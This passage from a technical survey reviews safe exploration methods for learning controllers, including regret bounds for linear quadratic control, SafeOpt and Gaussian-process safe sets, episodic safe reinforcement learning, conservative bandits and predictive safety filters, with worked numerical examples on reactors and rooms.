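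The general theorem is that for every plant outside a degenerate class and every algorithm, including those that probe at random, there is a nearby plant on which the regret is at least of order √(m²nT), apart from logarithmic factors. The bound depends on the learner not knowing which changes to the plant it can rule out. If the engineer already knew b, the disturbances alone would reveal a, and the pair of plants in the example would no longer be a problem.

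In *Finite-time System Identification and Adaptive Control in Autoregressive Exogenous Systems*, Lale, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2021) do obtain regret that grows only as a power of log T. They study plants described by their past inputs and outputs, and compare the learner with the best controller in a given set. Their algorithm re-estimates the plant from closed-loop data in increasingly long rounds. This works when the controllers in the set already keep the signals persistently exciting, so that ordinary operation supplies the information that the LQR learner must incur extra regret to obtain. If the learner explores once and then stops updating its model, the regret again grows as √T.

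### Constraints at every step

None of these controllers has to keep the plant within limits. A learner that does can lose more from the same model error. Suppose the best controller would hold the expected temperature exactly at its upper limit, because cooling is expensive. A learner whose prediction may be wrong by ε has to stay about ε below the limit. The best controller would let the temperature rise further if the limit allowed it, so the cost curve is not flat there, and the margin raises the cost in proportion to ε. Adding the separate cost of probing brings the regret back to order T^(2/3).

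Dean and co-workers showed in 2019 how to add probing noise without violating robust constraints. In 2021 Yingying Li and co-workers gave an adaptive algorithm for such constraints with regret of order T^(2/3), measured against the best safe linear controller. The 2025 part of *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* lowered the regret to order √T for plants with one state and one input.

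The improvement comes from the constraints, which can themselves help the controller learn. Suppose the room's expected next temperature must stay within 1 degree of the target. At a deviation of 4 degrees, the gain of 0.62 would give an input of −2.5 and an expected next deviation of 2.4, so the controller has to apply −5.2 instead. For every deviation above 1.7 degrees, the limit replaces the rule u = −0.62x with u = 2 − 1.8x. With a normal disturbance of variance 1, the controller has to make a correction on one side or the other at roughly one step in seven. The records then lie on several lines, so the controller can tell a from b, just as it can with records under two different gains.

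The learner gets this information without any probing. Its model error falls as 1/√t, so even if each step loses performance in proportion to the error, the total loss over the run is only of order √T. The 2024 part of *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* calls this effect "free exploration", and it requires disturbances large enough to push the plant into its limits regularly. For a broad class of nonlinear benchmarks, the paper proves a √T bound when a single disturbance has a reasonable chance of carrying the state across the whole permitted range, and a T^(2/3) bound without this condition.

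When disturbances are small, the learner learns very little from the constraints but also loses very little to them. The 2025 algorithm explores for about √T steps under a known safe controller, then checks whether the disturbances are small or large. If they are small, it uses the best unconstrained gain and corrects the input when necessary. Ignoring logarithms, it corrects at most a fraction T^(−1/4) of the steps, with a loss of about T^(−1/4) each time. Over 10,000 steps, that is at most 1,000 corrections with a loss of about 0.1 each, or about 100 in total. If the disturbances are large, the algorithm refits the model in rounds of doubling length and adjusts every input to be safe for all the plants that still fit the data.

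The constraints speed up learning, but a plant with tight limits still costs more to run than one without them. Regret does not include this extra cost because it is measured against a benchmark that must obey the same limits.

### An optimistic controller, scaled back

In 2026, Hutchinson and colleagues achieved √T regret for plants with any number of states and inputs. They used chance constraints instead of robust ones, so their result does not improve on the T^(2/3) result for robust constraints in many dimensions.

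Their algorithm describes a controller by the variances and covariances of the state and input that it would produce in steady operation. For the scalar plant under gain k with probing variance s², the state has variance V, the input has variance k²V + s², and their covariance is −kV. The average cost qV + r(k²V + s²) is a weighted sum of these numbers. The chance constraints also become simple. If the deviation x is normally distributed around zero, then

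P(x ≤ β) ≥ 1 − δ holds exactly when V ≤ β²/z²

where z is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability δ. For a limit of 3 degrees and δ = 0.01, z is 2.33, so the variance may be at most about 1.66. In the room this requires a gain of at least 0.54, and in the reactor a gain between 0.73 and 1.37. The best unconstrained gains, 0.62 and 0.93, both satisfy the constraint.

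Because δ applies to each step, this still allows up to 100 expected violations in 10,000 steps. If the 1 per cent had to cover the whole run, split equally among the steps and between an upper and a lower limit of 3 degrees, the variance could be at most 0.38. No controller can achieve that, because the new disturbance at each step alone has a variance of 1.

The algorithm begins with a period of random inputs, lasting about √T steps, to obtain a first estimate. After that it works in phases. A new phase begins when the data have become substantially more informative, which happens only about log T times. At the start of each phase the algorithm does the following:

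1. It estimates the plant by least squares, leaving out the most recent measurements.
2. It chooses an optimistic set of variances, with the lowest cost that any plant consistent with the data could achieve within the limits. A semidefinite program, a type of optimisation that standard software solves efficiently, finds this set.
3. It estimates the variances that the known safe controller would produce.
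4. It mixes the optimistic variances with the safe ones, using as much of the optimistic set as possible while still passing a pessimistic test. The test adds an allowance for model error to the predicted variance.

Suppose the optimistic choice has a predicted variance of 1.60 and an allowance of 0.20, while the safe controller has a variance of 1.33 and an allowance of 0.05. The totals are 1.80 and 1.38, and the limit is 1.66. Mixing two thirds of the optimistic choice with one third of the safe one gives exactly 1.66. The allowances shrink as data accumulate, and once the optimistic allowance is below 0.06, the optimistic choice no longer needs to be scaled back. The actual algorithm uses a limit slightly below 1.66 to cover other approximations.

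The controller then moves gradually towards the new target, covering about 1/√T of the remaining distance at each step. If the gain changed suddenly, the state would still have the variance that the old gain produced, and the test would no longer describe the plant correctly. Similarly, leaving out recent data keeps the latest disturbances from influencing the current gain, so the state remains normally distributed given the older data, as the variance formula requires.

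In this scheme an error can add regret in proportion to its size, yet total regret still grows only as √T. This is possible because only uncertainty about the controller in use matters. When the algorithm runs a controller whose effects it cannot predict well, it collects data on those effects. Hutchinson and colleagues show that the squared uncertainty, summed over the run, therefore grows only as a power of log T. If 10,000 squared errors add up to 10, the errors can add up to at most √(10,000 × 10), or about 316. A learner that probes at random incurs separate regret from the probing and has no such guarantee.

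### What the guarantee assumes

The most important assumption is the known safe controller described in the first section. In the room, switching the controller off gives a variance of 5.3, over the limit of 1.66, and in the reactor it lets deviations grow without bound. A gain of 0.8 gives a variance of 1.33 in both plants and leaves a margin of about 0.3 degrees. An engineer who knew only that the plant was one of the two could start with that gain, and the algorithm would learn corrections to it.

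The theorem also assumes that the disturbances are normally distributed with a known covariance and affect every state, and that an upper bound on the size of the plant's coefficients is known. It applies only to runs longer than some minimum length. This minimum grows as the safety margin shrinks, and the proof does not give a practical figure for it. Adversarial disturbances and nonlinear plants need other methods.

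### Stabilising the plant first

Fisher and Annaswamy's method does not need an initial stabilising controller. They also object that many LQR methods rely on probing to keep the plant stable, so an operator who has to stop probing, for safety or because the actuators cannot produce the probing signal, may lose control of the plant.

Their algorithm, from December 2025, has two loops. The fast loop derives from the adaptive controllers of the 1980s. At every step it adjusts its estimates in proportion to the last prediction error, divided by the squared size of the signals, and chooses the input that should make the plant follow a stable reference model. The slow loop adds probing and, once the data are informative enough, changes the reference model to match the best controller for the current estimates.

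A simplified version of the fast loop can be followed by hand. Suppose there are no disturbances and the reference model removes the whole deviation in one step. The controller starts with the room's parameters, a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, but the plant is the reactor, whose true values are 2.1 and 2.0. From a deviation of 1 degree, the controller applies −1.8, which would bring the room's deviation to zero but takes the reactor's to −1.5. The controller then changes its estimates to 0.55 and 1.14. The following deviations are −1.7, 3.7, 2.5, −1.1 and −0.2. By then the estimates are 1.36 and 1.42, still far from the true values, but their ratio gives a gain of 0.96, which controls the reactor well.

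Fisher and Annaswamy prove that the closed loop remains stable with or without probing. Probing matters only for reaching the best gain, and with probing the regret is again of order √T. They probe with a sum of sine waves instead of random noise, so the engineer can avoid high frequencies where the model omits part of the dynamics. The amplitude of the probing shrinks as the controller learns.

They ran 1,000 simulated trials in each setting to compare the method with others, including on a marginally unstable plant. When all the methods started from a stabilising controller and probed strongly, the new one performed about as well as ordinary certainty equivalence. When the initial controller was unstable, the other methods also stabilised the plant eventually, but at a high initial cost that the new method largely avoided.

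Instead of a stabilising controller, the engineer must supply a reference model that the plant can match under some choice of feedback, and bounds on the unknown parameters. For a single input, these bounds include the sign of its effect and a minimum size for that effect. The method also doesn't enforce constraints at individual steps. In the worked example, the deviation reaches 3.7 degrees before the controller recovers, so a reactor with a limit of 3 degrees would have exceeded it. The method suits a plant that has suddenly changed and has no working controller left, such as a quadrotor with a damaged rotor, which Fisher and Annaswamy also simulate. A plant that already runs acceptably can use its existing controller as the safe starting point that Hutchinson and colleagues require, provided someone has verified that it meets the constraints with a margin.

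## From 2015: exploring only where safety can be shown

The regret results for linear plants rely on a formula with a few unknown coefficients. Many operators have no such formula. They may know only that a reactor runs safely at today's feed rate, and that a slightly different rate will give a slightly different result. In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm that uses this kind of knowledge. It starts from settings that the operator knows to be safe, tries a new setting only when the evidence so far shows that it is safe, and uses each result to enlarge the safe set. They tested it on synthetic problems, film recommendation and therapeutic spinal cord stimulation.

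### How a safe set grows

Let g(x) be the safety margin at setting x, for example how many degrees a reactor's peak temperature is below its limit. A setting is safe if g(x) is at least 0. Suppose the margin at the present setting, x = 0, is at least 1 and changes by at most 2 per unit of x. At a distance d the margin is then at least 1 − 2d, so every setting within 0.5 of the present one is safe. The learner can try 0.5, measure the margin there and extend the range of settings known to be safe.

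If the true margin is 1 − 0.5x, the reactor becomes unsafe beyond x = 2. With exact measurements, the learner finds a margin of 0.75 at 0.5, which certifies settings up to 0.875. Each trial at the edge of the safe set covers a quarter of the remaining distance to the true limit, so ten trials, including the one at 0, extend the set to 1.89. With a more cautious slope limit of 4, ten trials would extend it only to 1.47.

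Assuming too low a limit is worse. If the margin can actually change by 4 per unit, it may be −1 at 0.5, and the first step away from the starting point may overheat the reactor.

Real measurements contain errors, so SafeOpt describes the margin with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. The engineer chooses a kernel k(x, x′), which specifies how strongly the values at two settings are correlated. After each measurement the process gives a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for every setting. If the prior mean is 0, the prior variance is 1 and the measurement error has variance v, a single reading y at x = 0 gives

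μ(x) = k(x, 0) y/(1 + v)

σ²(x) = 1 − k(x, 0)²/(1 + v)

The learner's lower bound on the margin is μ − βσ and its upper bound is μ + βσ, where β sets the degree of caution. For y = 1.5, v = 0.01 and k(x, 0) = exp(−x²/2), the numbers are:

| Setting x | Mean | Standard deviation | Lower bound, β = 2 | Lower bound, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.49 | 0.10 | 1.29 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.35 | −0.12 |
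| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.69 | −1.49 |

SafeOpt combines these bounds with the slope limit L. A setting x′ joins the safe set if some setting x already in the set satisfies

lower bound at x − L |x − x′| ≥ 0

A variant popular in robotics drops the slope limit and accepts any setting whose own lower bound is high enough. In the table, this variant would accept the setting 0.5 with β = 2 but reject it with β = 3.

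SafeOpt chooses each trial from two groups of settings within the safe set. The first contains every setting that could still be the best, because its upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound. The second contains every setting that might enlarge the safe set, because a safety margin as high as its upper bound would certify another setting as safe. The learner tries the setting from either group with the widest gap between its bounds. The original algorithm uses a single function to measure both performance and safety. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) allows several separate safety functions, which suits a controller that has to perform well while keeping temperature and pressure within limits.

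### Safe regions that remain out of reach

SafeOpt converges to the best setting it can reach safely, which may not be the best safe setting. Suppose the reactor's margin is positive below 2, negative between 2 and 3, and positive again between 3 and 5, with the highest output at 4. To certify setting 3 from a setting x below 2, the learner would need a margin of at least 2(3 − x) at x. A margin that large would also certify every setting in between, including the unsafe ones from 2 to 3. If the slope limit is correct, no setting below 2 can have such a margin, so the learner will never try 4.

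Berkenkamp and colleagues prove in general that, as long as the confidence bounds hold, the safe set cannot grow beyond what the same rule would certify for a learner that knew the function perfectly. More data therefore do not help, and the operator cannot tell from the plant's records what output it is missing. A second adjustable setting sometimes helps, because the two regions may be connected through a combination such as a higher feed rate with more cooling. Otherwise the operator needs a safe starting point on the far side, or a backup controller that can rescue the plant from a bad trial.

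### Being able to return

SafeOpt also assumes that the learner can try any certified setting next. But in a plant with dynamics, the current state limits which states can follow. The reactor in the first section was within its limit at 2 degrees, but even full cooling could not keep it there.

Reinforcement-learning researchers describe such problems as Markov decision processes, in which each action moves the system from one state to another, possibly at random. A policy, or controller, selects the actions. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) point out that exploration guarantees tend to assume that some policy can eventually lead from any state to any other. Most physical systems would break before they had explored much, so Moldovan and Abbeel define safety by the ability to return. Finding the best exploration among all policies that guarantee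 a return is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. Their algorithm searches only some of these policies and may miss the best one.

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) added the return requirement to SafeOpt-style safe sets. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, covers systems with finitely many states and no randomness in the transitions. To join the safe set, a state needs a certified margin, a safe way in and a safe way back. For example, a rover that can drive down a crater wall but not up it has to stay out of the crater, even if the floor is flat and safe to stand on. If it later certifies a ramp from the floor back to the plateau, the floor can join the safe set. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SafeMDP explores the whole safely reachable region without getting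 stuck or violating the constraint.

In 2017 Felix Berkenkamp and co-workers extended safe sets to continuous states with a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the target that shrinks at every step when the controller works. Suppose this measure is the size of the deviation from the target. If the model predicts that a deviation of 1 will become 0.7, give or take 0.2, the deviation shrinks across the whole predicted range. If it predicts that a deviation of 2 will become 1.7, give or take 0.5, the deviation may grow to 2.2, so the learner cannot certify that state. More data narrow the predictions and let the safe set grow. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) note that the method is hard to use in practice because it calculates the safe set on a grid of states and requires someone to reset the system by hand at every time step.

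### Confidence bounds without a proof

SafeOpt is safe only if its confidence bounds contain the true function at every setting throughout the run. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) examined how programs calculate these bounds in practice. In the theory, β is the sum of two terms. The first is the function's norm, which measures how large and irregular the function is relative to the chosen kernel, and the second depends on the measurement noise, the data and the required confidence. The resulting bounds are often so wide that the learner cannot explore at all. As far as Fiedler and colleagues knew, every existing implementation had used some heuristic instead, often a constant β of 2, 3 or 4.

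Bounds of two standard deviations (β = 2) give 95 per cent confidence only for one setting at one time. Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10, and 10,000 data sets for each. These bounds failed to contain the whole function in about 27 per cent of cases on average, and the rate varied greatly between functions.

They then ran several versions of the algorithm 10,000 times on each of 100 functions. Final performance is the share of the possible gain above the safety threshold that the learner achieved. All figures are percentages:

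| Version | Runs that never started exploring | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 1.93 | 3.95 | 28.62 | 88.75 |
| Theoretical β, norm set to 2.5 | 3.16 | 0.86 | 13.38 | 88.76 |
| Theoretical β, correct norm of 10 | 30.40 | 0 | 0 | 82.45 |
| Theoretical β, norm set to 20 | 68.34 | 0 | 0 | 76.69 |
| LoSBO | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 90.90 |

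The heuristic was usually safe, which helps explain its good reputation in robotics. But on the worst function, more than a quarter of the runs caused a violation, and an operator cannot know in advance whether the plant resembles that function.

Fiedler and colleagues' first remedy is to calculate β from a sharper version of the theory, using the data collected so far. This prevented all violations when they supplied the correct norm. Too low a norm made the algorithm unsafe again, and too high a norm stopped most runs before they began. Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive a numerical limit on the norm from realistic knowledge of a plant.

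Their second remedy, LoSBO, therefore does without the norm. If y is a reading at x, E is the largest possible measurement error and L is the slope limit, LoSBO certifies x′ when

y − E − L |x − x′| ≥ 0

A reading of 1.1 with an error of at most 0.1 guarantees a margin of at least 1, and a slope limit of 2 then certifies every setting within 0.5. The Gaussian process only helps to choose which certified setting to try next, so a bad kernel or β can slow the search but cannot make it unsafe. If L and E are correct, safety is certain, not just probable.

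An engineer can interpret L and E much more easily than a norm, but still has to know them beforehand. Estimating L from trials does not solve this, because the trials themselves have to be safe. In the experiments, Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the true function and added 10 per cent, which nobody can do with a real plant. A normally distributed measurement error has no largest value E. There is also no proof that LoSBO will find the best reachable setting, although it performed best in these tests.

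SafeOpt and LoSBO both search a grid of settings, which becomes impractical with more than about three parameters. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* raises the same objection to grids and uses the Gaussian process directly to find the most informative safe setting. Fiedler and colleagues instead search the regions that LoSBO has certified as safe around past trials, which standard optimisation software can do with more parameters.

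### Learning unknown dynamics in episodes

A policy for a robot or a reactor has far more than a few settings. In 2026 two groups at ETH Zurich published algorithms that learn whole policies for systems with unknown dynamics and continuous states. Both algorithms divide operation into episodes and limit the expected total of a harmful quantity, such as collision energy, in each episode. As with other limits on expected totals, a single episode can still exceed the limit.

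Wendl and colleagues begin with a policy that is safe but inefficient, which an engineer can obtain from old data or a simulator. Their algorithm, SOOPER, published in January, lets a new policy act as long as

cost so far + pessimistic estimate of the cost to come < budget

The estimate assumes that the learner takes its next action and then hands over to the safe policy, and it includes an allowance for errors in the model. Suppose, ignoring the discount on later costs, that the budget is 25 and a robot has used 12. The model predicts a further cost of 9, and the allowance is 6. The total of 27 exceeds the budget, so the safe policy acts instead. Once new data reduce the allowance to 2, the total is 23 and the robot can try the action.

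Between episodes, the new policy trains inside the learned model. A simulated run ends whenever the safe policy would have to take over, and the learner receives a low estimate of the reward the safe policy would have earned from there. This favors behavior that earns more reward without triggering a takeover. A bonus for visiting uncertain states encourages exploration, which enlarges the set of policies the learner can show to be safe. Many earlier methods explored first and pursued reward afterwards, so their output could be arbitrarily poor during learning. Wendl and colleagues prove that SOOPER's cumulative regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, and that with high probability every episode meets the budget.

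The proofs assume normally distributed disturbances and known limits on how sharply the dynamics, reward and cost can change. The initial policy must be safe for every plant that the prior knowledge allows. The proofs also require a known bound on the norm of the dynamics, the same kind of bound that Fiedler and colleagues could not derive from practical knowledge.

In five simulated tasks, Wendl and colleagues trained the safe policy under incorrect dynamics, then let SOOPER learn under the correct ones. It stayed within the budget in all five tasks and matched or outperformed every other method that also did. It also succeeded at swinging up a pendulum from images of 64 by 64 pixels. On a remote-controlled race car, at 60 decisions a second, SOOPER learned to drive round tyres to a goal. Over five training runs, it roughly doubled the reward of the safe policy while staying within the budget.

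*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, May 2026) presents the second algorithm, SBSRL, which replaces the allowance for model error with a collection of possible plants. SBSRL draws M random models of the dynamics from a Gaussian process and trims them after each episode to agree with the new data. It then looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward whose cost stays within the budget, less a margin, in all M models. The policy must also pass through states uncertain enough to provide a minimum amount of information. If the safe policy with the highest predicted reward already does this, the learner gives up no predicted reward to explore. If no safe policy can, little remains to be learned, and the algorithm settles on the best safe policy it has.

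The safety proof needs at least one of the models to be close to the real plant. The probability that a single random model is close enough is at least

exp(−n(B²/2 + φ))

Here n is the number of state variables, B is the bound on the norm, and φ grows as the definition of "close" becomes stricter. With n = 2, B = 2 and φ = 1, the formula requires about 1,900 models for 99 per cent confidence. Raising B to 3 increases this to about 276,000. Vignola and colleagues used 30 models in their experiments with Gaussian processes and observed that, in practice, far fewer models are enough than the theory requires.

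For a given closeness, the margin below the budget must also grow with the square of the episode's length, so the proof does not extend to one endless episode. The other assumptions resemble SOOPER's, including that at least one policy is safe from the start. The final policy is nearly optimal only among safe policies connected to the initial ones by a continuous path of safe policies. Policies beyond an unsafe gap can stay out of reach, like the reactor setting of 4.

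SBSRL achieved near-optimal rewards without any violation in five runs on each of two standard simulations, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart. A version that checked only the average model violated the constraint in both tasks. The main experiments used a faster sampling scheme that draws each transition independently, which the theory does not cover. In a separate comparison, Vignola and colleagues tested the scheme the theory does cover. It also caused no violations, and its final returns were similar to those of the faster scheme, at −190 against −185 on the pendulum and −275 for both schemes on the cart. A third scheme, which drew new models after every episode, violated the constraint slightly on the cart.

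### What deep ensembles leave of the guarantees

The computing time of a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so both groups instead used a deep ensemble on the race car. A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks that each predict the next state, and both groups used the disagreement between the networks as a measure of uncertainty.

Vignola and colleagues state that this version is a heuristic and that their theorems do not cover it, because nothing guarantees that at least one of the five networks is close to the real car. SOOPER's takeover rule would still work if its allowance covered the model's true error, but there is no proof that an ensemble's disagreement does so. Networks trained on records of gentle driving may make nearly the same predictions about a skid and all be wrong. The proven probability of safety and bounds on performance therefore do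 not apply to the versions with neural networks, and the evidence for those versions comes from tests.

For the race car, Vignola and colleagues first collected 25,000 transitions with a safe policy, then did three training runs of 75 episodes each. They measured safety by the kinetic energy lost in collisions, with a limit that allowed light contact with the tyres. They report that SBSRL improved on the initial policy and remained safe throughout, while a version that used only the average prediction lost more energy in collisions. Even if all 225 episodes stayed within the limit, a controller with an independent 1 per cent chance of exceeding it in each episode would have about a one in ten chance of doing the same.

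SBSRL ran 25 times on each of five simulated tasks, including ones with a humanoid and a four-legged robot, starting from five different initial models. Vignola and colleagues report that it stayed safe in every episode and earned more reward than the other safe methods, including SOOPER.

### Exploring without resets

SOOPER and SBSRL need someone to return the system to a starting state after every episode, and both papers leave learning without resets to future work. Unlike a batch process, a cooling system or a continuous reactor has no natural episodes.

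*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, September 2026) presents CoLSAFE-MDP, an algorithm that runs without resets. It controls a system with finitely many states, such as a rover on a grid. The algorithm is given where each action will take the rover, but not how safe or valuable each cell is. Like SafeMDP, it adds a cell to its safe set only if the rover can reach the cell and return. It drives the rover through the safe set to the cell on the edge whose safety is least certain, takes measurements on the way and updates the set. Once the uncertainty is low enough throughout the safe set, it switches to collecting reward.

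Instead of a Gaussian process, the algorithm averages the readings taken within a distance λ of each cell. If N readings count equally, the average differs from the true margin by at most

Lλ + σ × √(1 + N)/N × √(2 ln(2S√(1 + N)/δ))

L is the slope limit, σ the noise level, S the number of cells and δ the permitted probability of failure. Under the paper's settings for a 20-by-20 grid, the bound is 0.33 after one reading, 0.14 after ten and 0.10 after a hundred. It never falls below 0.08, because the readings come from neighbouring cells as well as the cell itself. A new reading changes only nearby averages, so an update takes the same time however much data the rover has collected.

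The safety guarantee is stronger than an expected budget because, with probability at least 1 − δ, every step of the run is safe. The guarantee requires known values of L and σ and a safe starting set, but no bound on a norm. The performance guarantee is looser. With the same settings, the final policy may fall short of the best one by slightly more than 0.16 per step.

Murali and colleagues compared CoLSAFE-MDP with an earlier method based on Gaussian processes, using synthetic grids and terrain data from Mars, where slopes above 29 degrees counted as unsafe. On the synthetic grids, neither method violated the constraint, and their best rewards were comparable. On the Martian terrain, CoLSAFE-MDP had no violations and the earlier method had one. CoLSAFE-MDP took 0.79 seconds of computing time to explore, compared with 10.73 for the earlier method, and its final policy had a mean reward of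 0.98, compared with 0.57. The paper also reports that CoLSAFE-MDP certified 1,979 cells as safe, compared with 674 for the earlier method, but the stated grid of 40 by 40 has only 1,600 cells, so the count of 1,979 or the grid size must be wrong.

The Mars test used the same slope limit as the synthetic grid, 0.08. Even if neighbouring cells count as a full unit apart, that limit rules out a cell sloping 25 degrees next to one sloping 29. Terrain around a crater may well change faster than that. If it does, the absence of violations is encouraging but can't be attributed to the theorem.

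CoLSAFE-MDP also needs more steps than the earlier method to expand its safe set. Taking more steps to save computing may suit a rover with a slow processor, but in a factory a measurement usually costs more than the computing it saves. More importantly for a factory, the algorithm must be given the effect of every action on the system in advance. In a continuous reactor with unknown dynamics, the controller has to learn these effects, and the two algorithms that can learn them require resets, which are impossible in such a reactor.

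## From 2016: backup controllers and a guaranteed floor on output

A continuous reactor usually has a controller that already works. The operator can keep that controller in reserve while a learner tries other inputs, and require two guarantees: that the plant stays within its limits, and that output never falls far below what the old controller would have produced. Neither guarantee implies the other. A learner that shuts the reactor down whenever its predictions are uncertain keeps the temperature safe but produces nothing, while one that matches the old controller's output for a year could still overheat the vessel once.

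### A floor on output

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, studied the second guarantee. Their example is a company that wants to test new versions of its website but cannot afford to lose more than 10 per cent of its revenue at any point. They treat this as a bandit problem with K + 1 options. One option is the baseline, which earns a known average of μ₀ per round, and the K alternatives have unknown averages. At every round t the learner must satisfy

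total expected reward so far ≥ (1 − α) μ₀ t

where α is the share of the baseline's reward that the owner is willing to risk.

Suppose the baseline produces 100 units an hour and α is 0.05. Over 200 hours the baseline would produce 20,000 units and the floor is 19,000, so the learner may lose at most 1,000 units, or ten hours at zero output. Those ten hours can't come first, because the floor applies from the first hour. Each hour on the baseline adds 5 units to the learner's margin above the floor, and an hour at zero output uses 95, so the learner has to run the baseline for 19 hours before each hour that might produce nothing. An hour at 90 units uses only 5, and an hour at 110 adds 15.

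An option's reward is not known beforehand, so the learner has to use pessimistic estimates. Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, calculates a lower and an upper bound on each option's average reward. Like the standard bandit algorithm UCB, it selects the option with the highest upper bound. Before using that option, it adds up the rewards from all past rounds and the proposed next one, counting each round at the lower bound for its option. If the total is below the floor, it runs the baseline for that round instead.

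In the example, an untested option has a lower bound of zero, so the learner first tries it in hour 20. Suppose that after 16 trials the option averages 104 units, with a margin of error of 6. The learner now counts each of the 16 trials as 98 units, which is above the required 95, so trials it first had to count as total losses now add slightly to the budget.

A simpler method, BudgetFirst, runs the baseline until it has saved enough to cover the worst regret that ordinary UCB could incur, then explores freely. On a reward scale from 0 to 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret after n rounds is of order

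UCB without a floor: √(Kn)

Conservative UCB: √(Kn) + K/(αμ₀)

BudgetFirst: √(Kn)/(αμ₀)

With four alternatives, μ₀ = 0.5 and α = 0.05, the floor adds 160 to Conservative UCB's regret, however long the run. Without the floor, the regret would be about 200 after 10,000 rounds and 2,000 after a million, so the addition matters mainly in short runs. BudgetFirst would use about 8,000 of the first 10,000 rounds only to build up its budget.

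Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid added regret of order K/(αμ₀) in the worst case. The floor adds much less regret if the baseline is close to the best option and most alternatives are clearly worse, because the learner discards the bad options quickly and loses little while it runs the baseline. The worst-case rate stays the same even if the floor applies only at the final round. In simulations, an algorithm that had to meet the floor only at the final round had low regret but fell below it early in the run, when a company short of cash would need the floor most.

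The floor concerns expected rewards, and it holds with a chosen probability. Bad luck can still push actual output below it.

*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the floor to decisions that depend on changing circumstances, assuming that the expected reward is a linear function of known features of each option. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) finds that simple changes to the budget check and the way options are chosen can significantly improve performance.

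### When trials change the state of the plant

In a bandit problem, running the baseline always adds to the budget. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that this is not guaranteed when actions change the state of the system. A trial can leave a reactor cold or a warehouse empty, and the baseline then yields less than usual until the system recovers.

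The floor also becomes harder to define. No learner can guarantee a floor on actual rewards, because even the best policy can earn little by chance. Long-run averages are easier to compare, but they leave out what happens while the system moves from one operating state to another. Garcelon and colleagues instead compare the expected total reward of the policies the learner has run with what the baseline would have earned from the same starting state.

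The CUCRL2 algorithm estimates a model with confidence bounds and finds the policy that would be best in the most favourable model consistent with the data. Before running that policy, it adds up pessimistic values for the policy and those it has already tried, then subtracts an allowance for the transitions between policies. If the total is below the floor, it runs the baseline instead.

The allowance can account for most of the budget a trial needs. Suppose a trial lasts ten hours at a pessimistic estimate of 90 units an hour. With the same baseline and floor as before, it uses 50 units of the budget, which take ten hours to build up under the baseline. If moving into and out of the new operating state could reduce output by another 200 units, the trial needs 250, which take fifty hours to build up.

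CUCRL2's regret over T steps is of order √T, as it would be without the floor. But the learner may have to run the baseline for up to about √T steps, whereas in the bandit problem the number of baseline rounds hardly grows with the length of the run. CUCRL2 does use the data from its baseline steps to improve its model.

Garcelon and colleagues tested CUCRL2 on a simulated warehouse with room for six items. The baseline earned an average reward of 0.565 per step, and the best policy earned 0.603. CUCRL2 never fell below the floor in the first 15,000 steps at any tested value of α, while the same learner without the constraint often did. The tested version re-evaluated earlier policies with new data so that it could explore sooner, but the regret proof does not cover this change.

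The proof also assumes that every policy eventually reaches every state, the kind of assumption Moldovan and Abbeel objected to. If a reactor vessel can burst, the plant can enter a state it cannot leave, and the theorem no longer applies. A plant that can suffer permanent damage therefore needs a separate guarantee of safety. Garcelon and colleagues do not know whether a floor on output requires the assumption.

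### Checking each input before it reaches the plant

A predictive safety filter sits between the learner and the plant. It accepts a proposed input only if the system could still follow a safe path to a known safe region afterward. The filter stores this path as the new backup. If the next proposal fails the test, the filter applies the first input of the stored path instead. SOOPER's takeover rule, in the previous section, applied a similar test to an expected cost.

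The reactor follows x(t+1) = 2.1x(t) + 2u(t). Its temperature must stay within 3 degrees of the target, inputs must lie between −1 and 1, and for now there are no disturbances. Within 1 degree of the target, the backup controller u = −x stays within the input limits and cuts the deviation to a tenth at each step, so this region is safe.

Suppose the deviation is 0.8 degrees and the learner proposes an input of 0.1. The next deviation would be 1.88, well within the limit. But even under full cooling, the deviation would then grow to 1.95, 2.09, 2.39 and 3.02, so the filter rejects the proposal and applies −0.8. A proposal of −0.1 would lead to 1.48, from which full cooling brings the reactor to 1.11 and then 0.33. The filter accepts this proposal if it plans at least that far ahead.

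If the reactor starts in the safe region, the filter always has a backup path, because it keeps each path until it has found another. If there are disturbances, the path has to work for every disturbance in the allowed range. If the plant's parameters are uncertain, the path also has to work for all parameter values consistent with the evidence so far.

Control barrier functions restrict the input at each moment without planning a path. The engineer chooses a function h(x) that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. In a simple discrete version, every input must satisfy

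h(x(t+1)) ≥ (1 − γ) h(x(t)), with γ between 0 and 1

so the plant can approach the edge only gradually. The controller applies the permitted input closest to the learner's proposal. For high temperatures in the reactor, h(x) = 1.8 − x with γ = 0.5 permits inputs up to −0.19 at a deviation of 0.8. This rules out the −0.1 that the predictive filter accepted, but the check takes very little computing.

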